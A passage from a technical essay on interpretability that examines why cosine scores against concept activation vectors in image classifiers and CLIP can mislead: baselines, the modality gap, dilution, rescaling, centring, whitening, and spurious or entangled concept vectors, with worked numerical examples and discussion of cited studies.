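For example, a layer with two neurons might have the concept vector v = (1, −1)/√2. An image with the concept has activations (9, 10), and an image without it has (7, 12). The difference between them is (2, −2), a positive multiple of v, so v points in the right direction. But the images' cosines with v are −0.05 and −0.25. Anyone who counted the concept as present only if the cosine is positive would conclude that neither image contains it.

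The mean of the two images is m = (8, 11), and m · v is −2.12, so the difference-of-means method gives a bias of b = −v · m = 2.12. Adding this bias to the projections gives z · v + b = 1.41 for the image with the concept and −1.41 for the one without. The cosine leaves the bias out. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues keep it, and when they scale a classifier's v to length one, they also divide b by v's original length so that the boundary stays where it was.

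Baselines also distort comparisons between concepts. Suppose a second concept moves activations the opposite way, so its vector is −v. The image at (9, 10) has a higher cosine with the second vector (0.05) than with the first (−0.05), even though it contains the first concept and not the second according to the classifier's boundary.

m · v is the same for all images, so it doesn't affect how they rank by projection onto v for a single concept. It can affect how they rank by cosine, because the cosine divides m · v by the length of each image's activation vector, which shrinks the baseline more for images with longer vectors. Suppose m · v is −2. An image with the concept deviates from the mean by 0.5 along v and has length 10, so its cosine is (−2 + 0.5)/10 = −0.15. An image without the concept deviates by −0.5 and has length 20, so its cosine is (−2 − 0.5)/20 = −0.125. The image without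 the concept ranks higher because its vector is longer.

These baselines can be well above zero in practice. Many image classifiers pass their activations through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. No image then has a negative activation, and a neuron's average is positive unless the neuron never responds to anything, so the mean vector is away from the origin. If each activation followed a standard bell curve before the ReLU, independently of the others, its mean afterwards would be 0.40 and its mean square 0.5. Two unrelated images would then have a cosine of about 0.40²/0.5, or 0.32.

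Real networks have even larger values. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2022) ran images from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, through a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The average cosine between two images was 0.56, and the lowest for any pair was 0.23. In a ResNet with random weights the average was 0.99, so training reduced the effect. They also proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a wide layer with random weights and a ReLU will probably raise the cosine between two vectors, which suggests how large offsets build up across layers.

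Liang and colleagues stress that none of the models they measured has a ReLU as its last step. This is doubtful for the ResNet, since the standard design applies a ReLU at the end of each block, after adding the block's input back in. But the claim holds for CLIP's image and text networks, which had average cosines of 0.47 and 0.51. So a network can have a large offset without a final ReLU, though a final ReLU makes one likely.

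The average cosine of 0.56 between pairs of activation vectors also means that a baseline can shift the scores for a concept. If all the activation vectors are scaled to length one, the squared length of their mean equals the average cosine between pairs, so the mean has length √0.56, or about 0.75. The average cosine between the images and a concept vector v is then 0.75 times the cosine between v and the mean. If v has a cosine of −0.1 with the mean, the baseline for that concept is −0.075, whatever an individual image shows.

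### Many concepts share one vector

A present concept can have a low cosine even when the mean is at the origin. What counts as low depends on how large a cosine would be by chance. In a space of n dimensions, the squared cosines between a vector and n perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/n. The cosine with a random direction therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.022 in the 2,048 dimensions of a ResNet-50's last layer before the logits.

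The same sum limits how many concepts can score high at once. An image's squared cosines with perpendicular concept vectors cannot add up to more than 1, so at most four such concepts can reach 0.5, and at most 25 can reach 0.2. Suppose an image consists of exactly 25 equally strong, perpendicular concepts:

z = v₁ + v₂ + … + v₂₅.

Suppose an image's vector is the sum of 25 orthogonal concept vectors, each of length 1. Its dot product with each concept vector is 1 and its length is √25 = 5, so its cosine with each is 0.2. With 100 concepts the cosine would be 0.1, and with 400 it would be 0.05. Every concept is fully present, but each score is low because the other concepts add to the length of the image's vector.

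A cosine of 0.2 is nine times the chance standard deviation, even though it is far below the maximum of 1. A threshold of 0.3 would reject all 25 concepts.

However, the chance figure is no basis for a threshold, because real activations are far from random. The ResNet-18 layer above has 512 dimensions, so the chance standard deviation is 0.044. The cosine between two arbitrary photographs averages 0.56, nearly 13 times that.

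### A stronger concept can score lower

Dilution can also reverse the ranking of two images. Suppose a bold striped shirt in a crowded market contributes 3 units along the "striped" vector, and everything else in the picture contributes 12 units at right angles to it. The cosine is 3/√(3² + 12²), or 0.24. A faintly striped wall contributes 1 unit, and the rest of its picture contributes 2. Its cosine is 1/√(1² + 2²), or 0.45, so the weaker stripes score almost twice as high. This effect doesn't depend on how much of the picture the stripes cover, though coverage can cause separate problems.

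The projection, which keeps the length of the image's activations, would put these two images in the right order, with 3 and 1.

Whether that length should count depends on what it represents. According to *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026), ignoring length is useful when the pattern matters more than the scale, but it may discard something important if length represents confidence or signal strength. For example, if raising a photograph's contrast doubled all its activations, the projection would double for every concept even though the picture showed the same things. The cosine would be the better score in that case, although the projection is better in the market example.

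None of this affects the order of concepts within one image, only comparisons between images or with a fixed threshold.

### When the vector comes from text

CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both output vectors of length one. Training adjusts the networks so that a picture has a higher cosine with its own caption than with other captions. Even so, image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap. Liang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between the centre of the image vectors and the centre of the text vectors, which is large on a sphere of radius one.

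*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) measures the gap with cosines. On MSCOCO, the average cosine is around 0.3 between two images or two captions, but about zero between an image and a caption. These averages imply a distance of √(0.3 + 0.3), or 0.77, between the two centres, which is close to the 0.82. A red bird's score of 0.294 for "a red coloured breast" is about average for two unrelated images, but far above average for an image and a caption.

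The gap persists in other models of this type. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) lists gaps of 0.77 to 0.86 for four versions of CLIP and its open-source counterpart OpenCLIP, and about 1.13 for the SigLIP and SigLIP2 models.

CLIP's training objective does little to close the gap. It divides each cosine by a temperature, which ends up at 1/100, and exponentiates the result. If the right caption's cosine is 0.1 higher than a wrong one's, it gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the probability. The objective depends only on differences between cosines, so adding the same amount to every cosine would leave it unchanged, and a matching pair's cosine can stay far below 1. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to the random starting weights, which put the two networks' outputs in different places, and to training, which then keeps them apart. *It's Not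 a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes more of it to training. In a simulation, the gap appeared even without different starting positions or mismatched captions.

A gap that lowered every score equally would be harmless once people knew about it. To see why it doesn't, write an image vector as x = m₁ + p, where m₁ is the mean of the images, and a text vector as t = m₂ + q, where m₂ is the mean of the texts. Then

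x · t = m₁ · m₂ + p · m₂ + m₁ · q + p · q.

The term m₁ · m₂ is constant. p · m₂ depends only on the image, and raises or lowers that image's score on every phrase. m₁ · q depends only on the phrase, and is that phrase's baseline. Only p · q depends on whether the image matches the phrase.

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) find the 50 images most similar to a phrase, hide the concept in each, and measure how another model's output changes. Before computing any cosines, they subtract the mean of many text vectors from the phrase's vector. This removes p · m₂, the term that could push the wrong images into the top 50. The baseline m₁ · q remains, so scores for different phrases are still not comparable. They also make the concept vectors perpendicular to one another, but warn that both steps may be unnecessary or even add noise in some models.

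Simply moving the image and text vectors closer together is riskier. According to *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026), the gap is almost the same vector for every matching pair and roughly perpendicular to the image and text vectors. If both were exactly true, removing the gap would not change which phrase scored highest for a picture. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten image collections, using CLIP to choose the class name with the highest cosine for each image. As they shifted the images and texts towards each other in small steps, the gap shrank steadily, but accuracy rose at first and then fell.

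The reason is a term of the form m₁ · q. If g is the vector from the text centre to the image centre, shifting the images by −αg and the texts by +αg changes the score of class c by −α g · t_c, plus terms that are the same for all classes. Classes with a large −g · t_c therefore gain an advantage whatever the picture shows. At α = 0.5, where the two centres meet, Sato and colleagues found that these classes received more predictions, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 between −g · t_c and the number of predictions per class. Even if g is roughly perpendicular to the text vectors, the shift can change the prediction when the competing cosines differ by hundredths. This shift also leaves both groups centred away from the origin, so each class still has a baseline, though a different one. Two methods that reduce the gap through training kept accuracy steady or improved it.

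### Can training make the cosine arbitrary?

The scale of each coordinate can also change the cosine, and training does not always determine that scale. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) show this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for recommender systems that learn a vector for each user and item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

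Suppose a user has the vector (2, 1) and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The user's dot products with the films are 3 and 1, and the films' cosine with each other is 0. If we multiply every film's first coordinate by 3 and divide every user's first coordinate by 3, the user becomes (2/3, 1) and the films become (3, 1) and (3, −1). The dot products are still 3 and 1, so the system makes the same recommendations, but the films' cosine is now 0.8. Rescaling the second coordinate in the same way instead would make it −0.8. The user's cosine with the first film also changes, from 0.95 to 0.79 with the first rescaling and 0.47 with the second.

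Training usually includes a penalty on large numbers, and the form of the penalty determines whether the vectors can be stretched freely. If it applies to the product of the two sets of vectors, stretching doesn't change the penalty, so the cosines are arbitrary. Steck and colleagues find one permitted solution in which every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item. In a simulation with 1,000 items in five clusters, which items appeared similar varied greatly with the scaling. If the penalty applies to each set separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines are the best measure of similarity.

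Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect similar problems in deep networks. A simple example shows that rescaling a network with ReLUs can change the cosine without changing the output. Suppose an image has activations (3, 4) after a ReLU and the concept vector is (1, 0), so the cosine is 0.6. If we multiply the weights and bias leading into the first neuron by 10 and divide the weights on its output by 10, the network's logits stay the same for every image, but the activations become (30, 4) and the cosine rises to 0.99. Training tends to favour some scalings over others, for instance because it penalises large weights, but there is no reason to expect it to favour the one that makes the cosine good at detecting stripes.

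Bouhsine (2026) accepts the result in a reply titled *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, but blames the training objective instead of the cosine. If training itself keeps the vectors at length one, as CLIP's does, coordinates can't be stretched freely because that would violate the constraint. He concedes that scaling the vectors to length one after training does not help, and lists deep networks with several kinds of normalisation and penalty among the problem cases.

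His proof has a gap because it assumes that stretching must change the length of some vector. Multiplying the first coordinates of (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 by 1.34 and their second by 0.45 keeps both lengths at one but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8. His conclusion should still hold for CLIP's output, because no stretch would preserve the lengths of thousands of vectors pointing in varied directions. But his argument doesn't cover the hidden layers of an ordinary classifier, where researchers compute most concept activation vectors.

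### What centring repairs

One can correct for a baseline by subtracting the mean m and computing the cosine of z − m with v. In the two-neuron example, this turns (9, 10) and (7, 12) into (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose cosines with v are 1 and −1. For CLIP, subtracting the image mean from images and the text mean from texts removes every term except p · q. *SpLiCE* reports that after this subtraction and rescaling to length one, the average cosine is zero between images, between captions, and between images and captions.

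Even with an average of zero, whether zero is a good threshold depends on which images were used to compute the mean m. Suppose one image in 100 contains the concept, the group means are 2.83 apart along v, as in the two-neuron example, and the images in each group scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is then very close to the mean of the images without the concept, and about 49% of those images score above zero. If m came from a probe set with equal numbers of both kinds, zero would fall halfway between the group means, and only 8% of the images without the concept would score above it.

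Centring also changes the length in the denominator, which can give an unremarkable image a high score. An image very close to the mean might deviate from it by 0.1 along v and 0.1 in other directions. Its centred cosine is 0.71, compared with 0.24 for the bold stripes in the market. Centring doesn't prevent dilution, and the coordinates can still be stretched.

### What whitening adds

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) point out in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* that centred activations can still form a long, thin cloud. The few directions with the most variation then dominate the cosine, so the activations of unrelated images may point in similar directions. Whitening replaces each activation vector z with W(z − m), where m is the mean activation and the matrix W rescales the space so that activations vary equally in all directions and their coordinates are uncorrelated.

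Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 1 along v and 10 along a perpendicular direction that tracks brightness. A bright, striped image deviates from the mean by 2 along v and by 10 along the brightness direction, so its centred cosine is 2/√104, or 0.20. Whitening divides the brightness deviation by 10, which raises the cosine to 2/√5, or 0.89. Whitening therefore corrects dilution when the other content lies in directions where all images vary a lot, but it doesn't help when the dilution comes from 25 concepts that vary equally.

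Whitening should apply to both the image and the concept's shift in activations. The dot product of the two whitened vectors then ranks images the same way Fisher's discriminant does, provided the mean and W come from the probe set. Whitening thus turns a pattern vector's score into a filter vector's. It also removes the arbitrariness that Steck and colleagues describe, because stretching the coordinates before whitening only rotates the result.

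Cosines are still small after whitening. In 2,048 dimensions, a typical whitened vector has a length of about √2,048, or 45, so an image three standard deviations above average for a concept has a cosine of about 0.07. But whitening makes the chance figure of 0.022 a fair measure of how much the cosines of real images vary, and this figure is the same for every concept.

In practice, W is hard to estimate. With 2,048 dimensions, measuring variation in every direction takes at least 2,049 images, and measuring it well takes many more. A probe set of 100 images has no measured variation in most directions, so whitening would require dividing by zero in those directions.

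Chen and colleagues avoid this by replacing a normalisation layer in the network with a whitening layer and training for one more pass through the data. In an ordinary ResNet-18, images of different concepts had an average cosine of about 0.74, which was 0.94 times the similarity within concepts. With the whitening layer, the average cosine fell to 0.05 and the ratio to 0.35, while scene-recognition accuracy dropped only from 54.5% to 53.9%. This is good evidence that whitening separates groups of images, but it doesn't show how often an image's cosine with a concept vector gives the right answer, and it applies to a retrained network, not the original.

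### Scoring against other scores

Another approach leaves the activations unchanged and measures how unusual a cosine is for its concept. Suppose that in CLIP, images' cosines with "feathers" average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and their cosines with "stripes" average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02. An image scores 0.26 for feathers and 0.11 for stripes. Feathers has the higher raw cosine, but stripes ranks first by this measure because its cosine is three standard deviations above average, while the cosine for feathers is only one above.

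Uddin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Novel Category Discovery in Semantic Concept Space*, standardise concept scores in this way before using them to group images into new categories. For each concept, they subtract the mean score and divide by the standard deviation. This corrects for differences in baseline and spread between concepts without inverting a large matrix.

Nizan, Shrout and Tal (2025), in *Concept Retrieval*, use a different reference. They look for images that share a concept with a given image, and consider its raw cosine with a concept vector "too general" a measure of relevance. Instead they compute

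relevance = Φ((cosine − μ) / σ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same image's cosines with concepts from the whole dataset. If the cosines follow a bell curve, a relevance of 0.99 means that the concept fits the image better than 99% of the others do. This corrects for images that score high on everything. Since μ and σ are the same for all of an image's concepts, it can't change their order, and a concept with a high baseline keeps its advantage.

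A concept can also be present in an image without giving it an unusual score. A perfect wing detector would give 1 to images with wings and 0 to the rest. In a collection where 80% of images have wings, a winged image would score only half a standard deviation above average. In one where 1% have them, the same image would score almost ten standard deviations above average. A cutoff of two standard deviations would therefore miss every winged image in the first collection.

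Tokas and colleagues hide the patches of a picture whose cosines are more than 1.5 standard deviations above the picture's average, which selects about 7% of them. A picture without the concept would also have patches above that threshold, so the rule can suggest where a concept is only if other evidence shows that it is present.

The reference could instead consist of images known to lack the concept, and the result could then be read directly as the share of those images that score lower. Even so, standardising a concept's scores can't change the order of the images, so the AUC stays the same. If a diluted striped picture scores below a plain one before the correction, it will still do so afterwards.

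## When does the concept vector itself point the wrong way?

Centring and standardising don't change the concept vector, so if it points the wrong way, the corrected score still measures something other than the concept. The error can come from how researchers compute the vector or from the images they compute it from.

### Pointing along a concept and detecting it

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and an image's activations are

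(s + n, n),

where s is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and n measures something unrelated, such as brightness. Adding the concept to an image raises the first activation by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the concept direction is (1, 0).

The concept direction (1, 0) is a poor detector here, because brightness also raises the first activation. An image with the concept and n = 3 has activations (4, 3). An image without the concept and n = 5 has activations (5, 5). Their projections onto the concept direction are 4 and 5, so the image without the concept ranks first. Subtracting the second activation from the first removes n and leaves s, so the best separating weights are (1, −1), which point 45 degrees away from the concept direction. Scaled to length one, this filter vector gives projections of 0.71 and 0, so the image with the concept ranks first.

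The cosine with (1, 0) also orders this pair correctly, at 0.80 and 0.71, but it orders other pairs wrongly. If n can be negative, an image with the concept and n = −2 has activations (−1, −2) and a cosine of −0.45 with the concept direction, far below the 0.71 of the image without the concept. Its cosine with the filter vector is 0.32, compared with 0 for the image without the concept.

However, the filter vector doesn't show how the concept changes the activations. Adding half of (1, −1) to the activations (3, 3) gives (3.5, 2.5), which corresponds to s = 1 and n = 2.5. This adds the concept but also makes the image darker. The filter vector can also make TCAV's results misleading. If a class's logit equals the second activation, adding the concept doesn't change the logit, but the measured sensitivity to the scaled filter vector is −0.71. A vector may therefore be good at detecting a concept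 but bad at pointing along it, or the reverse.

The filter tilts further from the concept direction as n varies more. Suppose each neuron also has independent noise with variance 1, and n has variance N. Fisher's discriminant then gives the filter (N + 1, −N). If N is 0, this is the concept direction. If N is 1, the filter is (2, −1), which is 27 degrees off, and if N is 9, it is 42 degrees off.

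Differences in scale between neurons can widen the gap further. Suppose a concept raises two equally noisy neurons by 1 each, so the concept direction and the filter are both (1, 1). Multiplying the first neuron's activations by 10 changes the concept direction to (10, 1). It changes the filter to (0.1, 1), because a one-unit difference in the first neuron is now weaker evidence of the concept. The two vectors are then 79 degrees apart. Pahde and colleagues show a similar effect in a two-dimensional simulation that multiplies one coordinate by 1,000.

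### How well pattern vectors find the direction

The pattern vector of Pahde and colleagues is

h = cov(z, t) / σ²,

where z is the activation vector, t is 1 for images with the concept and −1 for the others, and σ² is the variance of t. For each neuron, this is the slope of the line that best predicts the neuron's activation from the label. A classifier does the reverse and predicts the label from all the activations together, so its weights have to cancel whatever else affects them. With only two label values, h points the same way as the difference of means.

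A pattern vector's accuracy depends on how well its probe set balances unrelated content between images with and without the concept. In the two-neuron example, suppose the probe set has two images with the concept, at (4, 3) and (6, 5), and two without it, at (3, 3) and (5, 5). The means are (5, 4) and (4, 4), and their difference is (1, 0), which is the concept direction. The difference is correct because n has the same average in both groups. If both images without the concept were at (3, 3), the difference would be (2, 1), which is 27 degrees off, although the weights (1, −1) would still separate the groups.

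To test this in real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differ only in the concept. They put timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and swapped the part that defines the species in computer-drawn birds. The change in activations within a pair gives the concept's true direction for that image. They averaged the cosine between this change and the concept vector over many pairs.

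For all three concepts, pattern vectors had a significantly higher average cosine with the true change than filter vectors did in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier. The filter vectors came from a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, and had the higher AUC, as expected from the two-neuron example. Rescaling each neuron's activations before training brought the filter vectors closer to the true direction, but pattern vectors were still closer.

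They also looked at which neurons had the largest weights in the "timestamp" vectors. Those in the pattern vector responded to timestamps, while some of those in the filter vector responded to other features. A filter can give large weights to such neurons and still be a good detector. In the two-neuron example, the second neuron contains no information about the concept by itself, but it has as large a weight as the first because it cancels n. The neurons with the largest weights in a filter are therefore a poor guide to how the network represents the concept.

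A timestamp is a favourable case for a pattern vector because pasting one onto an image adds nothing else. A photograph of a horse, however, usually contains grass too. If grass is more common in the horse images than in the others, the difference of means includes grass however many images there are. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues describe an irrelevant feature that appears in 99 of 100 positive images. The one exception barely changes the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that image. In their tests, more training images improved the classifiers but not the pattern vectors.

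The choice between classifier and pattern vectors matters less with very few images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the two were almost identical when trained on 10 images but differed when trained on 50. One likely reason is that 10 images show little of how activations vary within each group, so the classifier has little variation to correct for.

### Learning "horse" without any horses

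Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much a concept vector depends on things that merely resemble or accompany the concept. They first trained an ordinary classifier on ResNet50 activations from 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then ran it on more images without horses until it had wrongly labelled 50 of them "horse". They trained a second classifier to separate these false positives from the first classifier's 50 horse-free training images, and tested both classifiers on the same 100 images with horses and 100 without.

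Across all 148 concepts, the second classifiers averaged 74% accuracy and the standard ones 81%, as mentioned earlier. Guessing would get 50%, so the false positives were enough to achieve 24 of the standard classifiers' 31 percentage points above chance. The two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

The paper's printed algorithm gives the second classifier all the extra images instead of only the false positives. This contradicts the text and must be a mistake, because a classifier trained to separate one random set of horse-free images from another would be right only about half the time.

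For comparison, the two different concepts with the most similar vectors, "countertop" and "toilet", had a cosine of 0.54, and "sink" and "toilet" had 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a significant part of the standard classifiers' accuracy comes from spurious correlations, by which they mean features that predict a concept but aren't causally necessary for it.

The experiment alone doesn't establish this. The second classifier was trained only on horse-free images, but these were selected using the first classifier, which had learned from 50 horse images. Suppose the first vector pointed exactly along the concept direction, and horse-free images scattered equally in all directions around their mean. Some would land on the "horse" side of the boundary by chance. On average, these would differ from the other horse-free images only along the first vector. The second vector would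 then be close to the first, with similar accuracy, even though neither classifier had learned a spurious correlation.

The shared negative images also raise the cosine. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the three groups differ only by chance. Let P, F and N be the chance deviations of the horse images, the false positives and the negatives from a common mean. In a space with many dimensions, these deviations are nearly perpendicular, and if the groups are the same size, they have about the same length. Using differences of means, the two concept vectors are P − N and F − N. Their dot product is about N · N and each has length about √2 ‖N‖, so their cosine is about 0.5 even though there is no real difference between the groups. Real groups differ by more than chance, so this isn't an estimate of the actual effect, but it shows that 0.62 is less remarkable than it looks. The cosine between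 "sink" and "toilet" is a fair baseline only if those two classifiers shared their negatives in the same way.

Some of what the second classifiers learned may also be a real part of the concept. The false positives for "dog" seemed to share features of living animals. Dogs have fur and four legs, so a vector that responds to these features captures part of the concept, even if it can't distinguish dogs from cats. The false positives for "car" showed roads and buildings, which are much clearer examples of spurious features.

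Other results in the same paper are stronger evidence that the vectors are misaligned. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated images that maximised the cosine with each vector. The images for "boat" contained water, those for "car" roads, and those for "horse" grass or hay. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, accuracy fell to about 55% for the standard classifiers and 54% for pattern vectors, barely better than guessing. A cleaner version of the false-positive experiment would choose the lookalikes without the first classifier, for example by using photographs of empty pastures, and would give the second classifier its own negatives.

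They also tried to repair the vectors by subtracting the part that the two have in common:

v − (f · v) f,

where v is the standard vector and f is the one from false positives, both of length one. At the average cosine of 0.62, this removes 0.62², or 38%, of the standard vector's squared length. For "car", roads and vegetation became much less prominent in the generated image. But if f has also learned something real about cars, the subtraction removes that too. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues present it as a direction for future work and note that retraining with the false positives as extra negatives might work better.

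### Concepts that occur together

Two concept vectors can also become entangled, so that one responds to the other's concept. Suppose concept A always shifts activations by a, and concept B always shifts them by b. If B appears in a share p of the images with A and a share q of the images without A, the difference of means for A is

a + (p − q) b.

The vector for A is therefore correct if B is equally common in both groups. If "red" and "triangle" shift the activations by perpendicular vectors a and b of equal length, and triangles are 50 percentage points more common in the red images than in the others, the vector for "red" is a + 0.5b. An image whose activations consist only of the triangle shift b then has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the vector for "red".

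Nicolson and colleagues studied this by training networks on three versions of Elements, a collection of computer-drawn images of shapes with different colours and textures. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. In the second, only triangles were red, but they could also be other colours, and the cosine between the two vectors was slightly positive. In the third, all triangles were red and no other shapes were, and the cosine was close to the value for different vectors representing the same concept.

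The third result is unsurprising, since nothing in those images distinguishes "red" from "triangle". The second result shows how entanglement can produce a wrong explanation. Nicolson and colleagues ran TCAV on the class "striped triangles", which has nothing to do with colour. With the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers. With the second network, "red" did too. But the second network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on red. More likely, the "red" vector also partly represented "triangle".

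Vectors for concepts that exclude each other often had negative cosines with one another. Nicolson and colleagues take this to mean that the network has learned that a shape can't be both red and blue, and that the "red" vector also encodes "not blue" and "not green". The second claim must be right wherever the cosine is negative, but the negative cosine may come from how the vectors are computed rather than from the network. Suppose every image has exactly one of three equally common colours, and the network represents them by perpendicular shifts r, g and b of length one. The difference of means is r − (g + b)/2 for "red" and g − (r + b)/2 for "green". The cosine between them is −0.5, although the network's own directions for the colours are perpendicular. Images in Elements contain several shapes, so the effect there should be smaller.

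A cosine between two concept vectors can therefore reflect the network, the probe set or both. To separate them, one could take the network trained only on red triangles and compute its concept vectors from new images in which colour and shape are independent. Any remaining similarity would come from the network.

### Making the vectors perpendicular

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) try to remove entanglement by adjusting all the concept vectors together, without changing the network. They use CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labeled for 40 attributes. Beards and neckties often appear together in CelebA because both are common in images of men, and the pattern vectors for such attributes point in similar directions.

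They start with pattern vectors and minimise

L + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where L measures how badly the vectors fit the activations and α sets the weight of the second term. Each row of C is a concept vector of length one, so CCᵀ is a table of the cosines between all pairs. I is the table that perpendicular vectors would give, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The second term adds up the squared differences between the two tables. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.6 add 2 × 0.36, or 0.72, because each pair appears twice. A variant of the method gives chosen pairs more weight, so that it mainly separates the most entangled concepts.

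After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were almost or completely perpendicular in both VGG16 and a ResNet18. Erogullari and colleagues then used them for steering, which changes a model's output by adding a multiple of a vector to its activations. In an image generator, adding the original "necktie" vector to a portrait could also add a moustache or glasses. The adjusted vector added the tie with less effect on the rest of the face. The evidence for this difference is a few example portraits.

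In a second experiment, Erogullari and colleagues measured the effect of removing a concept. They put timestamps on 40% of the images of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network trained to recognise blond hair would also learn to use the timestamp. They added white boxes to 50% of the images with timestamps and 10% of those without. By the formula above, the "timestamp" vector should contain 0.4 times the shift for "box". Removing the original vector from the activations made the network slightly more accurate on images with timestamps, but much less accurate on clean images. The network did well on both when they removed the adjusted vector instead.

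The adjustment usually raised the average AUC at first, but the average then settled slightly below its starting value. Among individual concepts, "young" lost the most and "pale skin" gained the most. In a test with VGG16 on CelebA, α values from 0.0001 to 1 gave perpendicular vectors without lowering the average AUC, but much larger values made the average drop drastically. Erogullari and colleagues explain that a very large α would probably produce perpendicular vectors unrelated to their concepts.

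True concept directions also need not be perpendicular. CelebA labels both "goatee" and "no beard", for example. Adding a goatee to a face should lower its "no beard" score, but it wouldn't if the two vectors were perpendicular. If two concept directions are 60 degrees apart, any two perpendicular vectors must miss them by at least 30 degrees in total. The variant that weights chosen pairs can reduce this problem, but someone has to decide which overlaps are mistakes.

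Erogullari and colleagues use AUC as a stand-in for whether a vector points the right way. The results of Pahde and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because their filter vectors had the higher AUC but the worse direction. In the two-neuron example, if brightness is also a concept, its direction is (1, 1). Keeping that vector fixed and making the other concept's vector perpendicular to it gives (1, −1), which is the filter. Making vectors perpendicular can therefore improve detection by moving them away from the concept direction. The steering and removal experiments are better evidence for the method, because they test what happens when someone uses the vectors.

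### The negatives also define the concept

The images without the concept affect the vector as much as the images with it. For example, Martin's "striped" vector used texture images as positives and random photographs as negatives. Nearly all the positives would have been close-ups of a texture, but very few of the negatives would have been. By the formula for entanglement, the vector contains almost the full shift for "close-up of a texture", so a dotted or woven surface might also score high. Using other textures as negatives would remove most of that shift.

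Nicolson and colleagues found a more serious case in medical images. They trained a ResNet50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and made vectors for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. When they used random images of skin lesions as negatives, the classifiers for these features were only 50 to 65% accurate. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised their accuracy to between 60 and 75%.

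However, the more accurate vectors made less sense. Concepts with opposite meanings were now often the most similar. "Regular vascular structures" had a cosine of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures", and zero or negative cosines with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the opposites were similar because they shared a set of negatives, and conclude that neither version of the vectors could support meaningful TCAV scores.

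A simple model shows how this can happen. Let s be the shift from having any vascular structures, and let r be a perpendicular shift that makes them regular, with −r making them irregular. If the negatives are images without vascular structures, the concept vectors for regular and irregular structures are s + r and s − r. When s is twice as long as r, their cosine is 0.6, because both mostly encode the presence of vascular structures. If the negatives are instead an equal mix of regular, irregular and absent, the vectors become s/3 + r and s/3 − r, and their cosine is −0.38. Comparing regular structures directly with irregular ones gives 2r, which is the direction for regularity itself.

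### How much the vector changes between runs

Even with well-chosen images, a different sample gives a different concept vector. Suppose the true difference between the group means has length 1, and images scatter around their group's mean with a total variance of 25 over all dimensions. The squared distance between the average of 50 images and the true mean is then about 25/50, or 0.5. The concept vector is the difference between two such averages, so its error has a squared length of about 1. This error is as long as the true difference and nearly perpendicular to it.

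| Images in each group | Cosine with the true difference | Cosine between two runs with new images |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The cosine between two independent runs is the square of the cosine with the true difference, so repeating the procedure lets you estimate how far sampling error turns the vector. But if both runs used the same 50 negatives, the cosine between them would be 0.75 instead of 0.50, even though each vector would be just as inaccurate. Nicolson and colleagues made 30 vectors for each skin-lesion concept by drawing new random negatives for the same 70 positives, so differences among those vectors don't include the error from the choice of positives.

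Pahde and colleagues found that classifiers' filter vectors also depended on the random seed and on how strongly training penalised large weights, especially with little data. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that when many boundaries separate the training images perfectly, which one the classifier learns depends on the training algorithm. Two common algorithms, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, gave vectors with clearly different weight distributions.

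Agreement between runs also can't reveal a bias they all share. If every set of horse images contains grass, the vector from every run will partly encode grass, and adding more such images will make the runs agree more closely without removing the bias.

The choice of layer matters too. Nicolson and colleagues added a "striped" vector to the activations in one layer of a ResNet-50 and compared the effect on a later layer with the effect of adding that layer's own "striped" vector. The two effects were more alike than with random vectors, but they didn't match, even when the later vector was adjusted to fit as well as possible. This suggests that a concept that shifts all images equally in one layer will shift them differently in another, so it may not have a single exact direction in both.

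### Real and generated example images

Collecting images for every concept is slow, so some researchers generate them instead, as Chiaburu and colleagues did for the animals. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, tested whether generated images give the same concept vectors as real ones. They collected real images for 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects, and made 200 images per concept with each of three generators. They computed the vectors in two late layers of four image classifiers, using differences of means.

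The table gives the average cosine between the vectors from real and generated images, and the average CLIP similarity of the images themselves.

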